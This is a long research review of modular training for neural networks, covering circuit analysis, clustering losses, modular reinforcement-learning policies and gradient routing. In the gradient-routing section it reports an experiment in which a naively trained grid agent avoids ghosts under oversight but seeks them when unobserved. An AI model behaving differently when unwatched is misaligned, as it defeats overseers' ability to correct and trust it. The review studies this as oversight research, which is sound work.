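For addition modulo 59, the network takes two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. It learned a representation of each number during training. Its wiring then looked like a tree with three roots, each a separate module. Two of the modules arranged the numbers in a circle, and the third arranged them in a three-dimensional bow tie.

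Liu and colleagues then disabled one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module. They compare the arrangement to a majority vote that corrects errors.

Each module probably supplies partial evidence, which the last layer adds up. An ordinary vote doesn't fit these numbers well, because if each module could find the answer by itself, removing one would leave two correct votes and accuracy would barely change. Neighbouring numbers on a circle of 59 are only about six degrees apart, so one circle may only narrow the answer to a handful of candidates. Another circle, with the numbers in a different order, could rule out most of those. After one module is removed, the other two still do far better than guessing, which would be right 1.7% of the time.

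On this interpretation, the modules have separate connections but don't perform separate functions. A person can usefully study the geometry of each module alone, but can't predict which sums the network will get wrong without it. The drop might also be partly an artefact, because the last layer was never trained with a module missing. Retraining only that layer after removing a module would help to separate the two explanations.

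Sparse training can make modules less dependent on each other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* compares sparse and dense training in image classifiers, with the same competition between modules. Modules specialised in both cases, but the sparsely trained ones could work individually, while the densely trained ones relied on each other. Liu and colleagues' addition network had very sparse weights, yet its modules still depended on one another, so having few connections isn't enough to make modules independent.

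The layout also varies from run to run. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights, the wiring between the second hidden layer and the output changed noticeably, though the modules mostly stayed in place. Other random starting points gave quite different trees, usually with an odd number of modules, which they take as support for the idea that the modules vote. An analyst who had worked out how one such network functions would have to redo much of the analysis after retraining it.

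### Networks with memory

A recurrent network feeds its units' activity back into the network at the next time step, which gives it a memory. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the same method to a recurrent network with 400 hidden units on a 20-by-20 grid. The network was given the correct responses as it learned 20 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with rodents and primates. The tasks share subtasks, so a good solution can reuse the same group of units in several of them. The penalty combined L1 on all the weights with an extra penalty on the recurrent weights, based on the distance between the units they connect.

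About 100 units remained important after training. The researchers grouped them by how much their activity varied in each task, without using their positions, and checked whether units in the same group were neighbours on the grid. One measure was the share of units with no member of their own group in the eight surrounding positions. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. The units were far more clustered than in the shuffled versions when the network was trained with the length penalty, but no more clustered than chance with L1 alone or no penalty. A harder set of 84 tasks gave similar results.

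This is good evidence that units with related activity end up close together, but weaker evidence that the penalty created the groups. Earlier work had already found groups of units with similar activity in ordinary recurrent networks trained on such tasks, though nothing in ordinary training places those units side by side. Part of what the length penalty adds is therefore a spatial arrangement of the groups, and some of that is only relabelling, since swapping units leaves the computation unchanged. Fewer or shorter connections at the same accuracy would be a more substantive gain. On the 20 tasks, with the units in a two-dimensional grid, the method gave a better trade-off between error and wiring than L1. The two methods were about the same when the units were in a line or when the network was trained on the 84 tasks.

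### Does it make circuits easier to find?

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether modular training speeds up the analysis of a network. It compared five MNIST classifiers: one with no penalty, one with L1, one with L1 and swaps, one with the length penalty and one with the full method. To find a circuit that detects closed loops, a program gave each network a 3 and replaced the activity of one unit at a time with that unit's activity on an 8, which has loops where the 3 is open. If this moved the output towards the output for the 8, the program added the unit to the circuit. A second search used pairs such as 4 and 9 to look for a circuit that detects straight lines.

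| Training | Gap between circuit and network, loops | Gap, straight lines | Search time, loops | Sparsity of the loop circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 95.5% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s | 96.3% |
| Length penalty | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s | 98.2% |
| Full method | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 98.6% |

Nainani's conclusion that the method significantly improves automated circuit discovery is broader than the table supports. The large improvement comes from using any penalty at all, and for straight lines the full method's lead over L1 is well within the margin of error. The search was less than 2% faster than on the unpenalised network. The circuits were also sparser partly because the networks were sparser to begin with. Nainani estimated the margins by resampling images, not by training each kind of network several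 times, so they don't cover the run-to-run variation that Liu and colleagues saw. Swapping raised memory use during training by almost half and made training much slower. As Nainani acknowledges, a network constrained this heavily may also have units that respond to unrelated things, and a small circuit made of such units wouldn't be easy to read.

All of this is early work on small networks. Soligo and colleagues later applied the length penalty to reinforcement learning, which "Modules in policies trained to navigate small grids" covers. Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza, in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, used a related penalty that favours spatial locality on a much larger network, a vision transformer trained on 100 categories of photographs. They tested the resulting clusters by patching activity from one run of the model into another.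 At one setting, a cluster was 2.79 times as effective at producing the behaviour by itself as a random set of the same number of units, and the effect grew with the strength of the penalty. Beating a random set is a weak test, but the growth suggests that the penalty was concentrating the computation. Single units were no more likely to have a single meaning than before, so Nainani's concern remains.

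### Penalising weak boundaries

Clustering losses skip the geometry and penalise connections between groups directly. This requires a measure of how well a network divides. Filan and colleagues used the normalised cut, or n-cut, from image processing. They treat the network as a graph in which the strength of each link is the absolute value of a weight, then divide the units into k groups X₁, …, X_k and compute

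n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links leaving group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total link strength of each unit in the group, added together. A link inside the group counts twice because it joins two of the group's units. Suppose a network has two groups, each with internal links totalling 9, and the links between the groups total 2. Each volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. A lower n-cut is better. Dividing it by k gives roughly the share of a group's connection strength that goes to other groups, here 10%.

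Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for all but the smallest networks, and the result can change abruptly when a weight changes slightly, which makes it awkward to train on. Filan and colleagues instead penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix. The k smallest eigenvalues are zero if the graph splits into k completely separate pieces, and close to zero if it almost does. The eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights as long as no two coincide, so training can push them down.

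Any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut of each shuffled network. If the trained network's n-cut is no lower than those of its shuffles, the sizes of the weights explain the clusters, regardless of how the weights are arranged.

The regulariser was tested on small fully connected networks that classified shrunken MNIST digits. The results are averages over ten runs, each with 12 groups.

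| Regulariser | 90% of weights removed | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues say that the regularised networks are more clusterable in both senses, with little loss of accuracy. But before pruning, these networks were on average less clusterable than their own shuffles. The penalty had lowered the n-cut by making the weights uneven, but had not arranged them well. The regularised networks were clearly more clusterable than their shuffles only after pruning, and their accuracy was then nearly four points lower than with pruning alone. Even in those networks, about 46% of a group's connection strength still went outside the group.

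An alternative that takes less compute changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. This made fully connected networks more clusterable, especially with pruning, without reducing accuracy. Neither method worked on convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time.

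### A clustering loss that lost its main result

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, proposed a simpler penalty called enmeshment loss. They reported that it divided image classifiers into clusters that specialised in different categories and had smaller circuits. In July 2025 they withdrew the paper, saying that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques hadn't scaled well in further experiments.

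*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the earlier version, defines the clusterability C of a layer as the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all the squared weights. If a unit has one weight of 0.8 inside its cluster and one of 0.2 leading out, C is 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94. With k equal clusters and random weights, C is about 1/k. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, reached only 0.6 with two clusters, compared with about 0.5 for random weights.

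Training rewards a high C alongside accuracy. Discovering the clusters first gave no lasting advantage, so the researchers cut each layer into four equal blocks before training. Fixed blocks make sense because the units of an untrained layer are interchangeable, so any block can take on any role. The resulting loss also takes much less compute to calculate than one that needs eigenvalues.

Training with the penalty made a one-layer transformer completely clusterable, and it still solved its task, modular addition. On CIFAR-10, accuracy held up and the circuits for each category were smaller. The researchers found these circuits by removing connections one at a time as long as performance allowed. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average. The penalty acted on only 1,024 connections out of more than 271,000 parameters, so deleting those couldn't account for the difference,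 and the rest of the network must have reorganised.

The claim about specialisation failed a control test. The researchers had switched off one cluster at a time, then all but one, and checked the accuracy for each category. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. The 2024 paper reported this test only for the clustered network. The 2025 paper repeated it on an ordinary network divided into arbitrary blocks, and the blocks specialised just as much as the clusters.

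Results were less encouraging in language models. Golechha and colleagues retrained Gemma, a small model from Google, on chemistry questions with and without the clustering loss. Clusters did not specialise in particular kinds of question in either version, and the clustered version performed worse. In GPT-2, clustering seemed to reduce redundancy. When the researchers ran only one cluster at a time, three or four clusters of the ordinary model could often each give the right answer, compared with one or two in the clustered model. On most examples, though, no single cluster of the clustered model could give the right answer.

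Golechha and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect clustering to make networks clearer. By the packing argument behind superposition, one block of 64 units has room for far more features than four separate blocks of 16, so clustering shrinks the space an analyst has to search. But the smaller space can still be crowded, and the argument doesn't imply that each block will hold features that belong together. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", and suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail. The section "Structure in the wiring and structure in the function" returns to how researchers test whether clusters match functions.

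One response is to reward differences in how units activate instead of how they connect. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) adds three terms to an image classifier's loss. The first makes images of the same category activate similar sets of units, the second makes different categories activate different sets, and the third is an L1 penalty on activity, which silences units that contribute little. These terms directly encourage functional modules, but only ones that match the labelled categories. An agent's observations don't come with such labels, so someone would have to decide in advance which situations should activate different modules.

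## Modules in policies trained to navigate small grids

Soligo and colleagues ran the most direct test of these penalties on reinforcement-learning agents. They trained policies with a length penalty, used an algorithm to divide each trained policy into modules, and then changed one module's weights at a time to see how the agent's behaviour changed. The first version of the study, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025), had only one task and described a policy with two parallel modules, one for moving along the x axis and one for the y axis. The later version has three tasks and a new method for finding modules.

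### The tasks and the penalty

All three tasks use MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for testing agents. The first two are the obstacle task and the key task described earlier. The third extends the obstacle task to a 3D grid.

In the first task, the actor receives eight numbers and outputs a score for each of the four moves. The project page for *Induced Modularity and Community Detection* lists the inputs as separate x and y coordinates for the goal and each obstacle. With two hidden layers of 32 units each, the actor has 8 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 1,408 weights.

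Soligo and colleagues keep the positions and swaps of brain-inspired modular training, but multiply each connection's length by the logarithmic penalty on its weight:

R = Σ d · log(1 + |w|),

where d is the length of the connection with weight w. The pressure to shrink a weight is then proportional to d/(1 + |w|). A connection of length 2.5 and weight 4 is under a pressure of 2.5/5 = 0.5, which is the same as for a connection of length 0.5 with a weight close to zero. Long connections can therefore survive if they are strong. The penalty mostly clears away weak long connections, and it could leave a few strong ones that join otherwise separate modules.

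The penalty covers only the actor, so the sparse wiring can show how the agent chooses its moves but not how it estimates future reward.

A penalty like this is riskier in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. A classifier is given the correct answer for every training example, however badly it is doing, but the grid agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. If the penalty removes useful connections before the agent has learned to reach the goal, the agent may collect almost no reward and so have little information about which connections to restore. The strength and timing of the penalty therefore affect the data the agent learns from as well as the shape of its network.

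After Soligo and colleagues prune the actor and train it further, about 90% of its parameters are gone. For the first task, that would leave roughly 150 of about 1,500 parameters, counting biases. A person could plausibly trace that many connections by hand, but the number would grow quickly with the size of the actor.

### What the agents lost

Soligo and colleagues found that the policies split into structurally separate modules as λ, the strength of the penalty, increased. At the strength where modules appeared, average return over ten runs was 11.4% and 12.5% lower on two of the tasks and 0.8% lower on the third. Training took about 17% longer.

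A loss of 11% or 12% might be fine for a research agent whose purpose is to be studied, but it would be hard to accept in a robot that has to avoid people. If an ordinary agent reaches the goal in 95 of 100 episodes, a drop of 11.4% leaves about 84 successes and roughly triples the failures, from 5 to 16. The 0.8% loss is more encouraging because it shows that a modular policy can sometimes perform almost as well as an ordinary one, but with only three tasks it's hard to say why the losses differ.

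### Finding the modules

Soligo and colleagues wanted to avoid identifying modules by eye, which is possible in a network this small but is subjective and doesn't scale. In the first version of the study, they used the second eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, which records how strongly each unit connects to the others. The eigenvector assigns each unit a number, and strongly connected units tend to get similar numbers, so the units can be clustered by their numbers. A single eigenvector is best suited to splitting a network in two, but a task with three axes may need three modules.

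The later version builds on the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks, from *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). A 2023 retrospective with the same main title calls the method greedy, meaning that it takes whichever step helps most at the time and doesn't search every possible division. Each unit starts in its own community. The algorithm moves units one by one into a neighbour's community whenever that raises a score called modularity, until no single move raises the score. It then treats each community as one large unit and repeats the process.

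The modularity score is

Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²],

with one term for each community. Here m is the total strength of all the links, L is the strength of the links inside the community, and D is the total link strength of each of its units, added together. The first part of each term rewards links inside the community. The second subtracts the share that one would expect if the same links joined units at random.

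The random comparison works well for friendships, because any two people could be friends. In a layered network, most pairs of units can't be connected. For example, a unit in the first hidden layer has no links to other units in its layer, or directly to the outputs. A module that runs from the inputs to the outputs is therefore long and thin, with far fewer internal links than it would have in the random comparison, so the algorithm can sometimes improve the score by splitting it.

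In a tiny hypothetical network, one chain of units runs from an x coordinate through two hidden units to "move right", and another runs from a y coordinate through two hidden units to "move up". The weights along each chain are 2, 1 and 2. Nothing connects the chains, so they are clearly two modules.

| Division | Modularity score Q | Share of link strength inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each chain is one group | 0.50 | 100% |
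| Each chain is cut at its middle link | 0.55 | 80% |
| Everything is one group | 0 | 100% |

The second division, which separates each coordinate from the move that depends on it, gets the higher Louvain score. But this ranking can change even when the computation stays the same. If the hidden units pass on positive values unchanged, a chain with three weights of 1.59 still multiplies its input by 4. With these weights, cutting both chains in the middle would score only 0.42, less than keeping them whole.

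Soligo and colleagues therefore judge modules by two other properties. One is isolation, which is high when little connection strength crosses between modules. The last column of the table shows a simple version of it. If a stray connection of strength 0.5 joined the two chains, the links inside the chains would make up 10 of the total strength of 10.5, or about 95%. With the chains cut in half, the figure would be 8 of 10.5, or about 76%. Isolation is correctly higher for the whole chains, but it is highest when the entire network is one group, so it can't be the only criterion.

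The other property is correlation alignment, the extent to which the activity of units within a module rises and falls together. In the example, the activity of the second hidden unit in a chain depends entirely on the first, so the two are strongly correlated even though the link between them is weak. Units in different chains respond to different coordinates, so their activity is uncorrelated unless those coordinates happen to vary together. Correlation alignment therefore favors keeping the units of a chain together and putting different chains in different modules. The extended algorithm merges communities to get modules that score well on both properties.

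Detecting modules from activity as well as wiring makes them more likely to correspond to functions. But coherent activity inside a module is then weak evidence that training produced a functional module, because the algorithm selects groups for it. Correlations also depend on where the agent goes. If it usually approaches the goal diagonally, its x and y distances to the goal shrink together, and units that handle different axes will look related. Changing the weights gives better evidence of function.

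### Disabling a module

In the first version of the study, Soligo and colleagues replaced every parameter in one module with −5. The agent stopped moving up and down but still moved left and right towards the goal, and it didn't run into obstacles. When they did the same to the other module, the agent moved up and down but not left or right. In the later version, they used −50 on all three tasks. Disabling a module made moves along its axis much less frequent, and they report that the failure rate of moves along the other axes didn't increase. They take this as evidence that decisions about different axes are highly independent.

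Part of this result was inevitable. The output units for "up" and "down" belong to the vertical module, so disabling the module overwrites the parameters that set the scores of those two moves. The policy turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so a move with a score of −50 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² when an alternative has a score of 0. Giving the same output units a large negative bias would also stop an agent from moving up and down in an ordinary network without modules, so the loss of those moves does not show whether the hidden units form modules.

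The probabilities must also add up to one, so if two moves disappear, the other two have to become more frequent. Suppose the scores are 2 for left, 0 for right, 3 for up and −1 for down, which gives probabilities of about 26%, 3%, 70% and 1%. Suppressing up and down raises left to about 88% and right to about 12%. The agent's continued horizontal movement is therefore not evidence of independence either.

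The suppression isn't always complete. Disabling one group in the key-task network cut vertical moves by 95%. The remaining moves could have occurred because the intervention left some of the parameters behind a move's score unchanged, or because large negative weights multiplied negative values and produced positive ones. Relative coordinates are often negative, so multiplying them by −50 can strongly activate a unit the intervention was meant to silence. Freezing units at their average activity would avoid this problem.

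The network could have put "left" and "up" in the same module, or divided its work between approaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. Soligo and colleagues report that it consistently grouped the moves by axis. The remaining moves could also have stopped making sense after the intervention. In a network without separate modules, overwriting half the hidden units would probably change the scores for left and right as well, and the agent might start walking away from the goal. In the example above, left stays 7.4 times as likely as right because the intervention doesn't affect either score. This should happen if the modules are separate, so checking whether the remaining moves still make sense is a test of that separation.

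Disabling a module is still a fairly weak test. If no connections run between two modules, disabling one can't change the scores the other computes, so the intervention mainly confirms that the few connections left between modules don't matter much. It doesn't show how the horizontal module chooses between left and right, or whether some of its units represent the goal and others represent obstacles.

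The failure rate is also easy to misread because Soligo and colleagues count failures per action. An agent that can only move horizontally can't reach a goal in another row, so it goes back and forth until the episode times out after 100 steps. This counts as one failure in 100 actions. In the full results, agents that got stuck had failure rates of around 1% per action, which is what such time-outs would produce. A low failure rate can therefore come from an agent that avoids obstacles but never completes the task. Counting collisions separately from time-outs would make the claim clearer.

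A more informative experiment would disable only the hidden units in a module and leave the output units alone. The agent could then still move up and down, and the experiment would test whether it chooses those moves badly while still choosing well between left and right. Disabling arbitrary groups of hidden units of the same size in an unpenalised actor, for comparison, would show how much of the effect comes from the modular training. Golechha and colleagues' claim about specialised clusters in image classifiers failed a control like this. Negating a module's parameters, which Soligo and colleagues also tried, is less one-sided than setting them all to −50, since reversed weights can raise a move's score as well as lower it.

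### Do the inputs already separate the axes?

Each of the eight inputs in the first task describes a position along one axis, and each of the four moves changes the agent's position along one axis. To get closer to the goal horizontally, the agent needs only the goal's x coordinate. The designers gave the network inputs and outputs that already divide into horizontal and vertical halves, though they didn't specify horizontal and vertical modules. A penalty on connections can then easily separate the halves, because it applies to every connection between them and many of those connections add little to the return.

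This makes the result less surprising, but the penalty still had an effect, since ordinary training with the same inputs and outputs produced a tangled network. The penalty made the task's existing division visible in the wiring, which is useful for checking how an agent works. But the result is weak evidence that the method could discover a division that nobody had built into the inputs.

Avoiding obstacles is harder to divide between a horizontal and a vertical module than approaching the goal. Suppose an obstacle is directly to the agent's right, at (1, 0), in one episode and two rows higher, at (1, 2), in another. Moving right is dangerous in the first case and probably safe in the second. A horizontal module that receives only x coordinates gets a 1 in both cases and must give "right" the same score. Two completely separate modules can partly compensate, because the vertical module can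 raise the scores for up and down whenever an obstacle is in the agent's row. But they can't make the choice between left and right depend on which row the obstacle is in.

An agent with fully separate modules would therefore have to be too cautious in some situations or too reckless in others, which may explain some of the lost return in the obstacle tasks. If so, the penalty would have changed what the agent computes as well as how it arranges the computation, and the modular policy would be a poor guide to how an ordinary agent avoids obstacles. Comparing how often modular and ordinary agents collide when an obstacle is directly beside them could test this.

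The key task raises a similar issue. Whether the agent should move left or up depends on which key is correct, so if the agent has to infer this from its inputs, both modules depend on the result. Each module could compute it separately, which duplicates the computation, or they could share a unit, which makes them less isolated. A division by axis would then be an incomplete description of the policy, because it omits the important earlier step of identifying the correct key.

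Mixing the coordinates before the network receives them would be a simple test of the method. The actor could receive x + y and x − y instead of x and y, so a goal two columns to the right and one row up would become (3, 1) instead of (2, 1). The information would be the same, but each input would depend on both axes, so the first layer would have to separate them. If horizontal and vertical modules still appeared in the later layers, that would be much better evidence that the penalty finds structure in the task and doesn't just preserve structure in the inputs. Training from pixels would be a harder version of the same test.

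### The Pong agent and its opponent

In Pong, the paddles move only up and down, so the moves can't be divided by axis as they can in the grid tasks. Soligo and colleagues gave the agent the coordinates of both paddles and the ball, along with the ball's velocity, and in their initial results the policy formed a single module. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The result is also consistent with the view that the modules in the grid tasks reflect divisions already present in the inputs and moves, though one game is too little evidence to confirm it.

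Even without separate modules, the sparse wiring showed which inputs and actions the policy used. The policy did not use the action of staying still, the ball's velocity or its own paddle's x coordinate, the last of which is unsurprising because the paddle moves vertically. More surprisingly, it relied on the opponent's paddle, which tracks the ball. The researchers later removed that input and retrained the agent, with little loss of performance. These first results came from a single run without pruning or tuning, with average scores of 3 to 6.

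Soligo and colleagues' summary for general readers says the agent had learned an incorrect proxy for the real task, which may be too strong. The agent's task was to score against this opponent, and the opponent's movements give real information about the ball. They might even replace the velocity that the policy ignored. If the opponent's paddle lags behind the ball, a paddle below the ball suggests that the ball is moving up. Relying on the opponent's movements would become a fault if the agent met an opponent that played differently. Changing the opponent and checking whether the agent plays much worse would test this directly.

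Retraining without the input shows that the agent doesn't need it to do well, but not how the original policy used it, because the retrained agent is a different policy. Still, this is probably the most practical result in the study. Inspecting the wiring revealed a dependence that might fail later, and retraining removed it. Watching the agent play its usual opponent would not have revealed the dependence, because the opponent and the ball moved together. The sparse wiring made the dependence easier to find, though an analyst could also have found it in an ordinary network by scrambling one input at a time.

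### Evidence from other agents

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the study or extended it to image inputs or much larger policies. The closest recent work uses different methods and agents, but it bears on two of the questions above: what disabling a module can show, and what happens when the inputs are images.

In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) trained agents whose units communicate mainly through discrete pulses, or spikes, somewhat like nerve cells. They assigned the roles of most modules beforehand. A controller module receives the observation, each action has its own module, and two "latent" modules are meant to hold internal state. In some networks they allowed no connections between the latent and action modules. In others they allowed a few, or used a learning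 rule that discouraged activity from spreading between modules.

They then tested 240 networks trained on CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Cutting the direct connections from the controller to the action modules reduced performance to about the level of random play, so the policy depended on those connections. To find out what the latent modules did, the researchers disabled them in two ways. A lesion cut only the latent modules' outgoing connections. A removal disconnected the modules completely and sent the signals they had received from the controller to the action modules instead.

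Lesions usually had little effect, and in some groups of networks they improved the return, whereas removals lowered it in every group, by a median of between 31 and 287. Ramavarapu and colleagues conclude that the latent modules act mostly as a sink, absorbing part of the controller's output, and that the trained policy depends on the action modules getting only the rest. Someone who had tried only removals would probably have concluded that the latent modules computed something important.

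Some of these results were also guaranteed, because in the networks with no connections from the latent modules to the action modules, a lesion couldn't change the agent's behaviour. The returns in those networks were identical. A version of the model without spikes gave a more worrying result. Lesioning one latent module reduced the return by a median of 77 and lesioning the other reduced it by 117, but lesioning both reduced it by only 3. The researchers suggest that the modules' small outputs balance each other. Tests that disable one module at a time, as in the grid study, would make each of these modules look important, even though the agent performed almost as well without either of them.

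The nearest comparison for image inputs is Norton's (2026) *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Norton used PPO to train agents to play Atari games from the screen, with no penalty on the length or number of connections. The early image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, and only the later layers learned. In Pong, trained agents used 1 to 11 of the 64 units in the first layer after these, compared with 58 to 64 when the image layers could also learn. More complicated games needed more units, with 17 to 26 for Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders.

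When Norton switched off the active units in the Pong agents, the score fell to −21, the worst possible. This test is also less demanding than it looks, because all the information about the screen passes through this layer, and switching off every unit that responds to anything leaves the rest of the network with almost none of it. Ordinary agents that used all 64 units scored −21 too. The result does rule out the possibility that the agent plays without looking at the screen. In Freeway, where the player has to cross a road, an agent can earn about 65% of the best score without looking, by constantly pressing "up", and some agents had active units that turned out not to matter.

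Three Pong agents trained in the same way ended up with 5, 7 and 11 active units and scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, respectively. Two of the three ordinary agents in the same comparison scored over 20. With so few runs the evidence is only suggestive, but the narrowest layer seems to have lowered its agent's score.

A policy with five active units is not necessarily easier to read than the grid agent's, because each unit has 3,136 incoming connections from features that random weights computed from the image, and none of those features has an obvious meaning such as "ball" or "opponent's paddle". In the grid study, a person could follow a connection back to an input and know what it stood for. The opponent's paddle in Pong was easy to spot for the same reason. An agent that learns from pixels would first have to form such quantities inside the network, and a penalty on long connections does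 not guarantee that it will keep them separate.

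## Assigning chosen behaviours to chosen parts of a network

The grid agent's modules formed under a penalty, and Soligo and colleagues had to work out afterwards what each module did. In gradient routing, the trainer instead decides in advance which part of the network will learn a behaviour, then uses labelled data to make the learning happen there. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tried it on image networks, language models and a small reinforcement-learning agent.

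### Blocking part of the backward pass

Training a network alternates between two computations. In the forward pass, the input travels through the layers to produce an output. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the output and calculates gradients, which measure how much a small change at each point in the network would change the error. The gradient at a unit is a sum over the units it feeds into, and gradient routing multiplies each term of that sum by a mask value α:

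g(v) = Σ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v.

Here g(v) is the gradient at unit v, u runs over the units that v feeds into, and ∂u/∂v is how strongly v influences u. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that path. The trainer can choose different masks for different training examples. The masks don't change the forward pass, so every unit still contributes to the output.

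The method takes only a few lines of code in a standard machine-learning library:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
    a = layer(x)
    x = mask * a + (1 - mask) * a.detach()
```

The `detach` command keeps a number but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. If a unit's activity is 3 and its mask is 0, the last line gives 0 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 3, so the next layer receives 3 as usual. But the only term that can carry a gradient is zero, so this example doesn't change the weights that produced the 3.

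In this version, the weights that take input from a masked unit can still change, and blocking the path through the unit also alters the gradients of all earlier layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. In their language models, this harmed general performance less than masking units did and let less of the target knowledge into the rest of the network.

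Gradient routing has more to specify than a regulariser, which needs only a strength, λ. It needs labels for at least some of the training data, a region of the network to hold the behaviour, and mask values, and Cloud and colleagues found that results were sensitive to all three. The region has to be big enough to learn the behaviour, and some regions work better than others. In language models, they used neurons because deleting attention heads damaged everything else too much. The labels determine only which weights an example may change, whereas those in a concept bottleneck determine what a unit must represent.

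### Diamonds and ghosts

The reinforcement-learning experiment tests whether a trainer can control an agent while seeing only some of what it does. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing one diamond and one ghost, and it should go to the diamond. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of these squares or after 32 steps. Each of the two squares is under oversight with probability p. If the agent finishes on a square without oversight, the trainer learns that it reached one of the two squares but not which one. The agent's observations include which squares are under oversight, so it can behave differently when the trainer can't see the outcome.

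The policy has two "experts", each a small network with 256 units per layer, and a gate that outputs a number Γ between 0 and 1. The policy weights the diamond expert's output by Γ and the ghost expert's output by 1 − Γ, then adds them. A final shared layer turns the sum into scores for the four moves. Training uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method older and simpler than PPO. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with two baselines, each with a single expert and no gate.

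| How the episode ends | Gradient routing | Naive training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, with oversight | Reward 1, update the diamond expert | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
| Ghost, with oversight | Reward 1, update the ghost expert | Reward −1 | Reward −1 |
| Either square, no oversight | Reward 1, update both experts | Reward 1 | Discard the episode |
| Neither square | Reward 0, update both experts | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |

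In gradient routing, the agent receives reward for reaching ghosts. The labels affect only which expert learns from the episode and which one the gate learns to favour. After training, the researchers fix Γ at 1, which removes the ghost expert and should leave an agent that seeks diamonds.

With 5% oversight, the diamond expert did about as well as the baselines with 30%, and it still outperformed them at 1%. Naive training produced an agent that avoided ghosts under oversight but, without oversight, went to a ghost when one was closer than the diamond. Agents trained with data filtering didn't learn the right behaviour below 40% oversight, however long they trained. The episodes that filtering keeps aren't a random sample, because the agent's own choices affect which ones are kept.

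The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradient routing. The naive agent learns its exploit gradually, and a later reanalysis found that stopping its training early made it perform about as well as the routed agent. Labels were also scarce only as a share of all episodes. Training covered about 10 million episodes on the grid, so 1% oversight could supply something like 100,000 labelled ones.

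In another comparison, an agent was trained on a random 10% of the data, selected by a filter with access to every outcome. This agent needed three to four times as much training to catch up with the routed agent, but its final return was about 0.2 higher, on a scale where reaching a diamond is worth at most 1. The routed agent lost return because it walked onto ghosts on the shortest path to the diamond. Its diamond expert had apparently learned to approach diamonds but not to go around ghosts.

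Routing also depended on the architecture. When the researchers fixed the gate at an equal mixture during training, the experts began to specialise but usually didn't stay specialised. With a gate but no routing, they didn't specialise reliably. The experiment therefore shows what routing can do in a network already built in two halves. Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic and narrow, and point out that the method only works if the policy still behaves coherently without one of its parts.

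### Absorption

Ghost-seeking doesn't spread into the diamond expert, even though at 1% oversight about 99% of the episodes that reach a square update both experts. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which the labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region. Those features also take part in the forward pass on similar unlabelled examples, where they already produce most of the right output. Little error remains, so the rest of the network gets only a weak training signal to learn the same thing.

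Suppose an output should be 10 and the region already supplies 9. The rest of the network then learns from an error of 1 instead of 10. The smaller error explains why an unlabelled example causes a small update, but not why the update should fall mainly on the chosen region. That would require another cause, such as units in the region responding more strongly to these examples.

Shilov and colleagues tested this most directly, in language models of up to 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, and deleted the reserved parts after training. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the remaining network predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about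 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. In the largest model, leakage stayed at 2% or less even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

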